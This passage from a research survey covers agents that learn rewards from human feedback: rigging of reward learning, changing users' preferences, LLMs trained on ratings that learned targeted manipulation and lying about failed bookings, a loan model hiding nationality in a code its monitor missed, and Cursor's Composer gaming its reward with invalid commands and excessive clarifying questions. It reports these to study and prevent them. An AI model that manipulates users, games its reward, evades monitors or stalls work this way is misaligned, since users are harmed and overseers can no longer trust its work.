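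The usual test, accuracy on held-out comparisons, did not reveal how poorly the scorers judged the planner's proposals. The scorer trained on human comparisons agreed with 97% of held-out human judgements, the best result of any scorer in the study. But the person had been unable to rank 55 of the 300 pairs, and the differences between the planner's proposals are as small as those within such close pairs. A scorer trained on 500 simulated comparisons reached 88% on held-out pairs, yet its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value.

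Bakshi and Bose varied how hard the planner searched but not how it discounted future rewards, so their results are only indirect evidence about long horizons. They report that hard search usually still did worse when they changed the planning length. A longer horizon and a harder search both give the planner more ways to find a plan that the scorer overrates.

The most effective remedy tested was to collect comparisons of the planner's own behaviour. Spending half of the 500 simulated comparisons this way raised the true return under hard search from 504 to 834. This form of exploration works because the person or program making the comparisons can recognise the failures. Another remedy limits the search according to how well the scorer ranks 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. When the true return determined the correct rankings, the drawer opened in all 50 runs. When the person whose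 judgements had trained the scorer ranked the pairs instead, it opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the check could not reveal a bias that the scorer and the person shared.

### Rigging and influencing the feedback

The agents discussed so far took the user's feedback as given and planned badly around it. An agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it can also choose actions to influence what it will learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two parts of such an agent. One predicts what will happen, including what people will say. The other is a learning rule that uses everything that has happened to assign probabilities to different reward functions.

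In their running example, a child decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. A banker's career would earn 10 by the banker's standard, and a doctor's would earn only 1 by the doctor's. Whether the child learns anything depends on what it expects its parents to say:

| What the child expects | What its question does | Type of learning |
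|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, but it doesn't know which | Reveals a fact that the child can't change | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | May lead to a different career depending on the parent, but the odds are the same for both | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, and father will say doctor | Lets the child pick its career by picking a parent | Riggable |

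A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions change the reward function it should expect to learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions may reveal but don't affect. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a loss that leaves it worse off by the standard of every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet it would have done better without that loss by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable.

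Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess match, and the agent earns a point if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if its side loses instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent gains by reversing the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

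Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer defined the correct goal. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. Without an answer, its learning rule gave each goal a probability of 0.5, so it went for the money and expected a reward of 4.9. Measured by the correct goal, it received −0.1 when it could have received 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked its father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but received an average of 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

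The agent that avoided its parents shows a limit of the earlier result that information never has negative value. That result assumes a fixed standard for judging outcomes. If an answer would change the standard, the agent may expect to do worse after hearing it. It then has a reason not to ask, regardless of how confident it is.

Rigging requires some foresight, since the agent gives up reward now for a more convenient goal later. If the child gives up the 1 now and the career follows one step later, asking the mother is worthwhile only if 10γ − 1 > γ, which means γ must be above about 0.11, and a child more myopic than that would ask its father.

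Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what people would have said if the agent had followed some default behaviour. For instance, an agent could pursue the goal that someone would have written down an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The agent can still influence what they actually write, but it gains nothing by doing so. Designers have to settle in advance what counts as the default and what counts as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An assistant that accepts corrections during use is open to this problem.

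### Whether an assistance-game agent would rig its learning

The critic of Armstrong discussed earlier argues that an optimal assistance-game agent has no reason to rig its learning, because the agent can't expect its belief to move in a direction it chooses. For example, the undecided writing assistant has a belief of 0.5 before a reply, and the average belief it expects afterward is also 0.5.

Armstrong answers that a rule can look like Bayesian updating without having this property. Suppose an agent gives two goals equal probability and then adopts whichever one its programmer names. If it can predict or influence what the programmer will say, it can choose its goal the way the child does. Its predictions and its learning rule contradict each other, because it treats an answer it caused as evidence of what the programmer wants.

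He also argues that harmful persuasion may not require rigging. A patient may want an operation only if they consent to it. An agent that has this goal and believes operations go well has a reason to talk the patient into consenting. In another example, a person refuses heroin when asked beforehand but would want more after someone had forced it on them. An agent that assumes people always know and pursue their own preferences may explain both reactions by inferring that the person wants heroin provided that nobody asks them first. This inference follows correctly from the agent's assumptions, and it implies that giving the person heroin without asking serves their preferences.

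The critic limits the claim to rigging relative to a fixed prior and doesn't dispute the other failures. Armstrong acknowledges that he at first misunderstood the objection. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about what to call the failure. An assistance game removes one motive for manipulation if the agent's model of people is right, but an agent with a wrong model can manipulate people while believing that it is serving them.

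### Agents that change what users want

In the heroin example, the agent's actions change the person's preferences. Milder versions can occur even when the agent's predictions are correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader currently gives good ratings to 60% of long articles and 50% of short clips, but after 20 clips in a row would come to like clips and give good ratings to 80% of them. By switching to clips, the agent loses an average of 0.1 good ratings per step for 20 steps, then gains 0.2 per step from then on. Switching gives a higher discounted return if γ²⁰ is above 1/3, which means γ above about 0.947. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore keeps sending articles, while one with γ = 0.99 sends clips and changes the reader's taste.

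Whether the change harms the reader depends on which preferences count. Every clip is a loss if we judge by the reader's original taste, but the agent has improved its service if we judge by the later one. Armstrong points out that most people would accept some changes of this kind, such as when an agent persuades someone to keep trying strawberries until they like them. We can't use ratings to decide which changes are acceptable, because the reader's ratings are sincere both before and after the change.

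An agent may acquire such an incentive even if its designers intended it to be myopic. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues described earlier, an outer loop that copied the best-scoring learners could create this incentive. A company might recreate that loop if it regularly keeps whichever version of an assistant has the best ratings over several months.

### Language models trained on users' approval

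Language models can learn to manipulate users even if they plan only one or two replies ahead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. Each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version and trained it to make well-rated replies more likely. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

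| Situation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge | 1 | To encourage the urge |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks and nudge the user into it |
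| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | 1 | To agree with the user, however extreme the views |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on harmful actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The training method explores only through random variation between replies, so the model reached these strategies through small changes that each earned slightly better ratings. Williams and colleagues expect methods that explore better to find more effective manipulation.

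In a further test with the therapist, most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. The opening text described this minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from such cues and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. A developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss this. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rose little or not at all.

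Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model worked somewhat better, but in some settings the trained model developed subtler manipulation that passed the filter.

The therapist and politics settings end after one reply, so the model has no later ratings to gain by changing the user. It mistakes approval for benefit, like the assistant that learned to agree with its user's mistaken opinions. The advice setting has a second step, because the user acts on the first reply and a pleasant experience can raise later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice always turns out well for the user in the short term. All the users were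 simulated, and the cues marking the gullible ones were probably clearer than in real conversations. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in products.

Williams and colleagues also list features of real people that an agent could exploit, drawing on earlier work by Carroll and others. People's emotions, beliefs and preferences can change, they often can't see what an assistant did behind the scenes, and they may rate a reply before its harm becomes apparent. When the harm appears only after the rating, an agent that counts only immediate ratings has more incentive to cause it than one that also counts later complaints, so a short horizon is not always safer.

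### Myopic optimization with far-sighted approval

Designers might still want useful long-term behaviour from an agent without giving it a reason to set up later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to train the agent myopically and let an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step the agent maximizes

immediate reward + approval

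and nothing else, so its own discount factor γ is 0. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge the action in advance, without using what actually happens afterwards.

Ordinary training can teach an agent a plan whose steps look harmless individually but together produce a high reward that nobody intended. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. Their training method, MONA, doesn't credit an early step with the later reward it makes possible, so the agent learns the step only if the overseer approves of it. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control anything that happens after the current step.

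Experiments compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The first step earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. In the second setting, a model reviewed loan applications, and under ordinary training it learned to pass on an applicant's nationality in a hidden code that a monitor missed. The third was a grid where an agent could block a camera and then collect the same reward twice. Models trained with MONA avoided the reward hack in all three settings.

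MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, so it would not help with users who reward agreement in a single reply, like those in the therapist and politics settings. In the booking setting, MONA would stop the second rating from influencing the first reply, but the agent can still earn a good rating immediately by lying about the booking. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Multi-step hacking can return if the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes, because later rewards then affect the approval of earlier steps.

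MONA's drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. The agent loses less performance when the overseer has good foresight, although even noisy foresight worked fairly well in their experiments. In January 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought those systems could do too little harm to justify the loss in performance.

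MONA also removes the agent's incentive to explore. Like any myopic agent, the undecided writing assistant would keep sending medium replies unless random variation in training made it try something else. The overseer can restore the incentive by approving of useful tests. As in the first section, a long reply yields information worth 0.72 in later replies at δ = 0.9. If the overseer adds that amount as approval, a long reply is worth 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22 to the myopic assistant and a medium one is worth 0.6, so the assistant sends the long reply.

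The decision to explore then depends on the overseer's beliefs about the user instead of the assistant's. If the overseer knows that some users dislike both extremes, it can withhold approval and spare them the tests that a patient assistant would keep running. It can also approve a test that the assistant considers worthless, such as asking the user about a plan the assistant is wrongly confident in. But if the overseer takes high ratings for long replies as proof that they help, it will approve more long replies, and a user who needs short ones will be no better off.

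## What has been measured in language-model agents that learn from users

An overseer could reward a myopic agent for useful tests, but the language-model products whose developers have described their live training don't appear to work this way. Their training rewards a reply for how the user reacts within the current task, not for what the next version of the model learns from that reaction.

Cursor Tab, the code-completion tool mentioned in the first section, is the clearest case. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

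0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only if p is above 25%.

Like the writing assistant's medium reply, showing no suggestion is safe but gives the agent no new information. Suppose users would accept a new kind of suggestion 40% of the time, but the model behaves as if they would accept it 20% of the time. An agent that maximized expected reward under that belief would never show the suggestion, so its belief would never change. Tab can escape this because it is trained with policy gradient, which lets the model act partly at random and reinforces actions that earned a high reward. But the escape is slow if the model already rarely shows the suggestion. In the simplest model of this kind, the average update towards showing the suggestion is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the current chance of showing it, so the update is about 25 times smaller at q = 0.01 than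 at q = 0.5.

### Where the learning persists

An agent can store what it learns in its context, in a memory file or in its weights. The context is the text the model is working from, such as the current conversation, and what the agent stores there is lost when the conversation ends. A memory file holds notes, usually about one user, that the agent writes and looks up later. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and changing them affects everyone who uses the model.

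Where an agent stores what it learns matters for exploration because a test is useful only while the agent remembers the result. For the undecided writing assistant, trying a long reply loses 0.1 at first and gains 0.08 on each later reply. If the assistant forgets everything after each conversation, the test is worthwhile only if the user will send at least two more requests in the same conversation. A mistaken note in a memory file can mislead the agent about one user for months, and a mistake in the weights affects all users at once.

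*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested exploration by describing a bandit problem in the prompt and asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 to choose an option. The only set-up that produced satisfactory exploration had GPT-4 reason step by step from a summary of each option's results that the researchers had prepared. Most of the failures looked like those of a greedy learner, because the model stopped trying the best option after some early rounds. These models are now several generations old, so the result is a baseline rather than a description of current systems. One remedy since then is to train the model across repeated attempts, as LaMer does. In 2026, Behdin and colleagues still considered it an open question whether a finite context can support exploration after release.

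Models may also learn little from context when they don't need to explore. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant that manages a calendar for a year. In each of 104 rounds, the assistant picks one of several overlapping events, and it can see what the user decided in earlier rounds. With five events, random picks would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time, but its error rate fell by only 9% between the first quarter of the year and the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about the same, and several smaller models got slightly worse. Increasing the number of past rounds that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could see from 1 to 20 brought no consistent improvement.

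### Comparisons that teach the model nothing

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they show someone two answers and adjust the model's weights towards the preferred one. In most versions, they collect the comparisons once, before training. In online RLHF, the model keeps generating new pairs as it improves, so the method for choosing pairs determines what it can learn.

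Some online methods use the optimism described earlier and favour answers that might still be much better than a baseline. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that such a method can waste its comparisons for a very long time. In their example, one question has three possible answers. Answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have 0. The model starts equally likely to give each answer, and the method's baseline is A.

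- The first pair has a 4/9 chance of leaving out A.
- In that case, the data contain no evidence about how B and C compare with A. The method optimistically treats both as possibly much better. A gets no such benefit of the doubt, because the method measures every answer against it.
- The next version of the model therefore almost always answers B or C. The method draws both answers of the next pair from this version, so it learns again only how B and C compare with each other.

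Let R be the highest reward possible under the method's assumptions, and β the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. The chance of drawing A is at most e^(−R/β) per answer. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, the model stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable score for e^(R/β)/2 rounds. With R = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β = 0.1 and more than 10^21 when β = 0.02. Regret grows linearly over these rounds.

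This method never stops testing, unlike the agents in the section on patience that gave up on a good option too early. But its comparisons can't resolve the uncertainty that drives its choices.

Li and Yan show that an obvious repair, comparing each new answer with one from the original model, can also fail if the original model is poor. Suppose the original model gives a terrible answer 99.8% of the time, and its other two answers are both good, but one is better. Both beat the terrible answer almost every time, so the comparisons don't reveal which is better. The guarantee of failure is much weaker here. With probability at least 1/64, the score stays just 0.01 below the best for about 1,000 rounds.

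One proposal is to compare answers from the current version of the model with answers from the previous one, and to update the baseline in the same way, so that the opponent improves along with the model. If there is no penalty for departing from the original model, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The proof covers only a bandit problem without prompts, which is very different from a chatbot that answers millions of different questions.

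### Exploring where past comparisons are thin

Another approach gives the model a bonus for comparisons unlike those it has already seen. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe each answer by a list of numbers taken from inside the language model. If ψ is the difference between the two answers' lists, the bonus is

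c · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where c sets the scale and the matrix V adds up the differences in all past comparisons. With a single number per answer, and V starting at 1, a pair that differs by 1 has a bonus of c before any comparisons. After 99 comparisons of the same kind, V is 100 and the bonus is c/10. A pair that differs in some other respect would still have nearly its full bonus.

The method produced modest gains in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after three rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2, which scores general answers, it reached 41.6, compared with 40.1 for the best earlier exploration method and 36.1 for training without an exploration bonus. On most other tests, it led the best alternative by about a percentage point or less. It did better on programming, where preferences between answers came from running the code. A different model went from solving 3.8% of medium-difficulty problems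 to 18.8% after training, compared with 15.2% for the best alternative.

Doubling the weight of the exploration bonus lowered the average reward on general prompts from 0.66 to −1.33. Zhang and colleagues also found that drawing both answers in a pair from the current model worked better than pairing an answer from the previous version with one from the original model. This fits Li and Yan's warning about a poor opponent. Li and Yan's three-answer trap, which arises when both answers come from the current model, did not appear, so it may be rare in practice.

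The comparisons in the general tests came from a reward model, a program trained to predict people's preferences. Both groups' methods also assume the Boltzmann model of choice, so they offer no protection when users prefer agreement to accuracy.

### Agents that keep notes on each user

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* gives an agent, PAHF, a file of short notes about each user rather than retraining its weights, which is a slow way to learn one person's tastes. When a request arrives, PAHF looks up the relevant notes, and if the request is still ambiguous, it asks the user before acting. If the user objects afterwards, a language model extracts the preference from the complaint and either rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one. For example, PAHF might record that a user likes Coke, serve her Coke when she is sleepy, and learn from her objection that she prefers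 tea then.

The study tested PAHF on household robot tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. The agent first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without any feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again, and tested it a second time. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly in the tests:

| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
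|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks, but gets no corrections | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Gets corrections, but can't ask | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could ask questions but not receive corrections did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes seemed unambiguous, so it rarely asked, even though it was systematically wrong. The same overconfidence stopped agents from asking in the off-switch game. Corrections solved the problem because the agent received them whether or not it thought it needed them.

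Asking questions added little to the final scores. Before the change, PAHF scored 2.6 points higher on the household tasks than the agent that only received corrections. After the change, the difference was 0.5 points, less than half the statistical error of either score. Asking helped mainly at the very start, when it prevented mistakes that the corrections-only agent had to make before it could learn from them. The shopping results were less clear, since even the agent that could only ask improved after the change. The agent without memory did not improve, so the tasks had probably not become easier, and the extra practice may have helped.

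The study also includes a proof that if preferences can change, an agent that never gets corrections makes mistakes in proportion to the number of tasks, while an agent that updates after its first mistake makes about one mistake per change. The second result assumes that the user objects to every mistake and that the objection reveals the right action. If users complained about only one mistake in five, the agent would make five mistakes on average before it learned of each change. PAHF's simulated users always responded when the agent was wrong, but real users often don't.

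PAHF decides whether to ask the user by checking its notes for gaps. It doesn't calculate how useful an answer would be later, so a long horizon doesn't affect the decision.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, train a calendar assistant to maximize a discounted sum of rewards over all rounds. Their method, PEARL, gives a small model a memory with room for a fixed number of strategies, such as which attendees or topics take priority. Because the objective includes later rewards, a useful strategy saved in week 2 can earn credit for better decisions in week 40.

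PEARL also rewards the model directly for using the memory. In round t of N, this reward has a weight of 0.5 × (1 − t/N), which falls from nearly 0.5 in the first round to 0 in the last, while the weight of a reward for ranking the right event highly rises from near 0 to 0.5. The designers in effect set the value of learning by hand, assuming that it declines as the assistant gets to know the user. The memory reward doesn't depend on whether the notes are correct, so an assistant could in principle receive it for using useless notes.

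| Version of the same small model | Average error rate | Fall in error from first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% | None |
| Untrained, with the memory | 41% | 5% |
| Trained to imitate correct decisions | 27% | 33% |
| Trained with PEARL | 12% | 76% |

A memory file therefore made little difference until the model learned how to use it. PEARL's test is fairly easy in two ways, though. The simulated users follow rules that stay the same all year, so the results don't show whether the assistant could recover from a change in priorities. The assistant also learns what the user decided in each round regardless of its own choice, as in the flight task in the first section, so it has a reason to remember but no reason to experiment.

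### Coding assistants that learn from acceptance

Commercial systems have far more users than these experiments, but their developers publish much less about them. Most of what follows comes from the companies' own reports, which independent researchers haven't checked.

Tab runs more than 400 million times a day, and Jain reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users' overall activity stayed the same, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. These figures measure nearly the same thing as the reward, so they show that the training worked as intended but not that the resulting code was better.

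How often programmers accept suggestions can be a poor measure of what they need. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimized its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept half of all 10-character suggestions and keep them, but accept only 30% of 100-character suggestions and later delete a fifth of those. The short suggestions have the higher acceptance rate, but each long one shown leaves an average of 24 characters in the code, compared with 5 for a short one. Partly in response to complaints, GitHub added the number of characters that users accept and keep to its targets, and it reports that a new model raised that number by 20%.

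Cursor has since extended live training from Tab to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

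Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. Its training originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In a second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Suppose the reward is 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user doesn't keep, and 0 for a question. If the user has a 40% chance of keeping an edit, the expected reward for making it is −0.2, so the model does better by asking, even if the answer won't improve the edit. Unlike the overconfident agents in the off-switch game, Composer asked too much, because its reward didn't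 account for the burden of questions on the user or the value of the answers. The team noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, Composer's rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to get away with. They say a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users want to get something done, so each trick becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice and complain about, although someone still has to read the reports. The reward didn't count either of these two tricks as a failure, and Composer's training reinforced both until its developers stepped in.

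Feedback will probably become slower. Composer currently gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between messages. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work. It may also become harder to tell which of many steps a complaint is about, the problem of misattributed feedback discussed earlier.

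### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of its users and more recent training data.

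OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the original reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.05, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.02 towards flattery. The honest reply stays ahead by 0.03 after any one change, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

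The warning signs before release were weak. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, staff had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

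This looks like a case of misread feedback, the third error in the first section. A larger live comparison would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because users did rate it well. The expert testers didn't have to rely on ratings, because they could compare the model's replies with OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns like theirs block a release even when the live comparison looks good, and will test for sycophancy before release.

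OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people come to regret having been flattered. But it also rewards the model for its effects on users over a longer period. As with the reader who came to like short clips, long-term satisfaction can rise because a model serves people better or because it has changed what satisfies them.

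### Whether agents should keep learning after release

Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning in systems that still receive a useful reward signal after release and operate in a world too complex for any training phase to cover. That world keeps changing. The agent's own actions may change it, as when a recommender shapes its users' tastes. Outside conditions and the developer's goals also shift, and situations arise that the training never included. Most systems that deal with people therefore still have more to learn, unlike a checkers program that has solved the game.

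Their strongest commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using an algorithm that learns from each match between a rider and a driver. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft reported more than $30 million in additional revenue per year. It had first tested the algorithm extensively by alternating between policies in live use. Completed rides also measure what Lyft wants much more directly than a rating measures whether advice was good.

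Behdin and colleagues argue against relying on periodic retraining, which companies already use, because it leaves people to decide when and how the system changes, so performance declines between updates. One objection to learning models is that they may change after developers test them, whereas a fixed model can be tested thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and that someone then has to intervene anyway. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that developers can restore if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

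OpenAI's experience supports the advice about a fallback, but it also shows that the speed of updates matters. Staff needed about two days of live use to decide that the model was misbehaving. With a new version every five hours, they would have released nine or ten more in that time, each trained partly on reactions to the flawed ones. Automatic tests can keep up with that pace, but they catch only problems that someone has already thought to test for.

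The sources disagree mainly about how far developers can trust the feedback. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where trustworthy signals exist, and they cite clicks, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback that many companies fail to use. But GitHub found that acceptance rates could favour the wrong suggestions, and OpenAI found the same problem with ratings. In both cases, as with Composer, the model did well on the measure its developers had chosen. People found the errors through other evidence, namely complaints from programmers, a falling rate of edits, or a tester's sense that the conversation felt wrong.

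## How an agent could revise its set of hypotheses

Bayes' rule doesn't account for the complaints and doubts that exposed the problems at GitHub and OpenAI, so an agent needs a separate procedure to reject or extend its set of hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo name two questions that economists have only recently begun to study: which wrong models people keep when they could switch to others, and how people should decide when they know their model may be wrong.

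### How fast a model check works

In the three-action example, both hypotheses predict a payoff of 0 for action 0, while the true payoff is −0.3. An agent that keeps taking action 0 could detect this error by comparing its average payoff with the prediction. With σ = 1, the average over t units of time has a standard error of 1/√t, so the gap of 0.3 equals two standard errors after about 44 units. An agent that keeps taking action 1 averages −1.3, while the nearest hypothesis predicts −3, and this gap of 1.7 equals two standard errors after about 1.4 units.

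The patient agent keeps taking the extreme actions, so it collects evidence against both hypotheses about 30 times as fast as the agent that settled. Without a model check, it uses this evidence only to move back and forth between the two hypotheses.

The agent has to check each action separately. Hypothesis H overestimates the payoff of action 1 by 2.3 and underestimates the payoff of action −1 by 1.7. The cycling agent spends half its time on each action, so these errors mostly cancel and H's average error is 0.3. A check of the overall average would again take 44 units of time.

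The writing assistant could run the same check on the user who dislikes both extremes. This user gives long replies good ratings 40% of the time, while the closer of the two hypotheses predicts 20%. After 16 long replies, that gap equals two standard errors. Medium replies would never reveal the mismatch, because both hypotheses predict their ratings correctly.

A check can also reject a true hypothesis. If the agent runs the check once, at a time fixed in advance, a true hypothesis's predictions will be off by more than two standard errors about 5% of the time. If the agent repeats the check after every observation, it will eventually reject a true hypothesis, so it needs a stricter threshold.

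No sequence of payoffs strictly contradicts the agent's model, so the agent also has to decide how improbable the payoffs must be under the model before it rejects the model. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that one can read their result on endless cycling as a prediction of what an agent does before it runs such a test and rejects its model.

### Tests that trigger a switch of model

An agent that rejects its model needs another one to act on. *Learning and Model Validation* (Cho and Kasa, 2015) studies a central bank that sets a target for inflation and believes that higher inflation lowers unemployment. In the simulated economy, only unexpected inflation does this, and the public comes to expect whatever inflation the bank targets. When the bank has only this model, it lets inflation climb to about 5%. Occasionally a run of chance data makes the trade-off look weaker, and the bank cuts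 inflation to zero, then lets it climb again.

Cho and Kasa give the bank a second model, in which there is no trade-off and the best target is zero. The bank then follows a routine:

1. It acts on one model and keeps updating that model's parameters.
2. Each period, it tests whether the recent updates have been larger than gradual drift would explain. The test needs no rival model.
3. If the model fails, the bank draws a new one at random, favouring models with better past forecasts.

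In the simulation, the bank switched to the second model after one of the sudden drops in inflation and effectively never went back, so inflation stayed at zero. Two more-conventional methods did worse. Testing for a zero trade-off within the first model made almost no difference, because inflation and unemployment are correlated, even though the bank can't exploit the correlation. Bayesian averaging started with equal weight on the two models and ended with almost all of it on the first. Both models misdescribe how the bank's policy affects the data, and the first fits better because of that effect.

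As the parameter updates become smaller, the bank ends up using one model almost all the time, the one least likely to fail the test by chance once its parameters have settled. That model isn't necessarily true or profitable, because each model can pass the test by adapting to the data that its own policy produces. In another example, the routine leads the bank to the wrong model.

An agent can also compare its model directly with a rival. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), the agent acts on one model and switches to the other when the data are sufficiently more probable under it, for example 20 times as probable. Suppose the three-action agent has a rival model with the true payoffs. While the agent rests at action 0, the log of the likelihood ratio grows by an average of 0.3²/2 = 0.045 per unit of time, so it takes about 67 units to reach the threshold of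 ln 20 ≈ 3.0. At either extreme action, it takes about 2 units.

A threshold of 20 protects a true model well against a single rival, because by a standard inequality the chance that the rival ever fits the data 20 times better is at most 1 in 20. But with K rivals the bound rises to K/20, and with enough of them one will fit by luck. For example, if 32 rivals each predict a different sequence of five coin tosses with certainty, one of them will be right, and it will fit 32 times better than the true hypothesis that the coin is fair. Ba shows that even the true model may not last against an unlimited number of rivals. An agent can address this by limiting the number of rivals and setting the threshold high relative to that number.

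### Which wrong models survive

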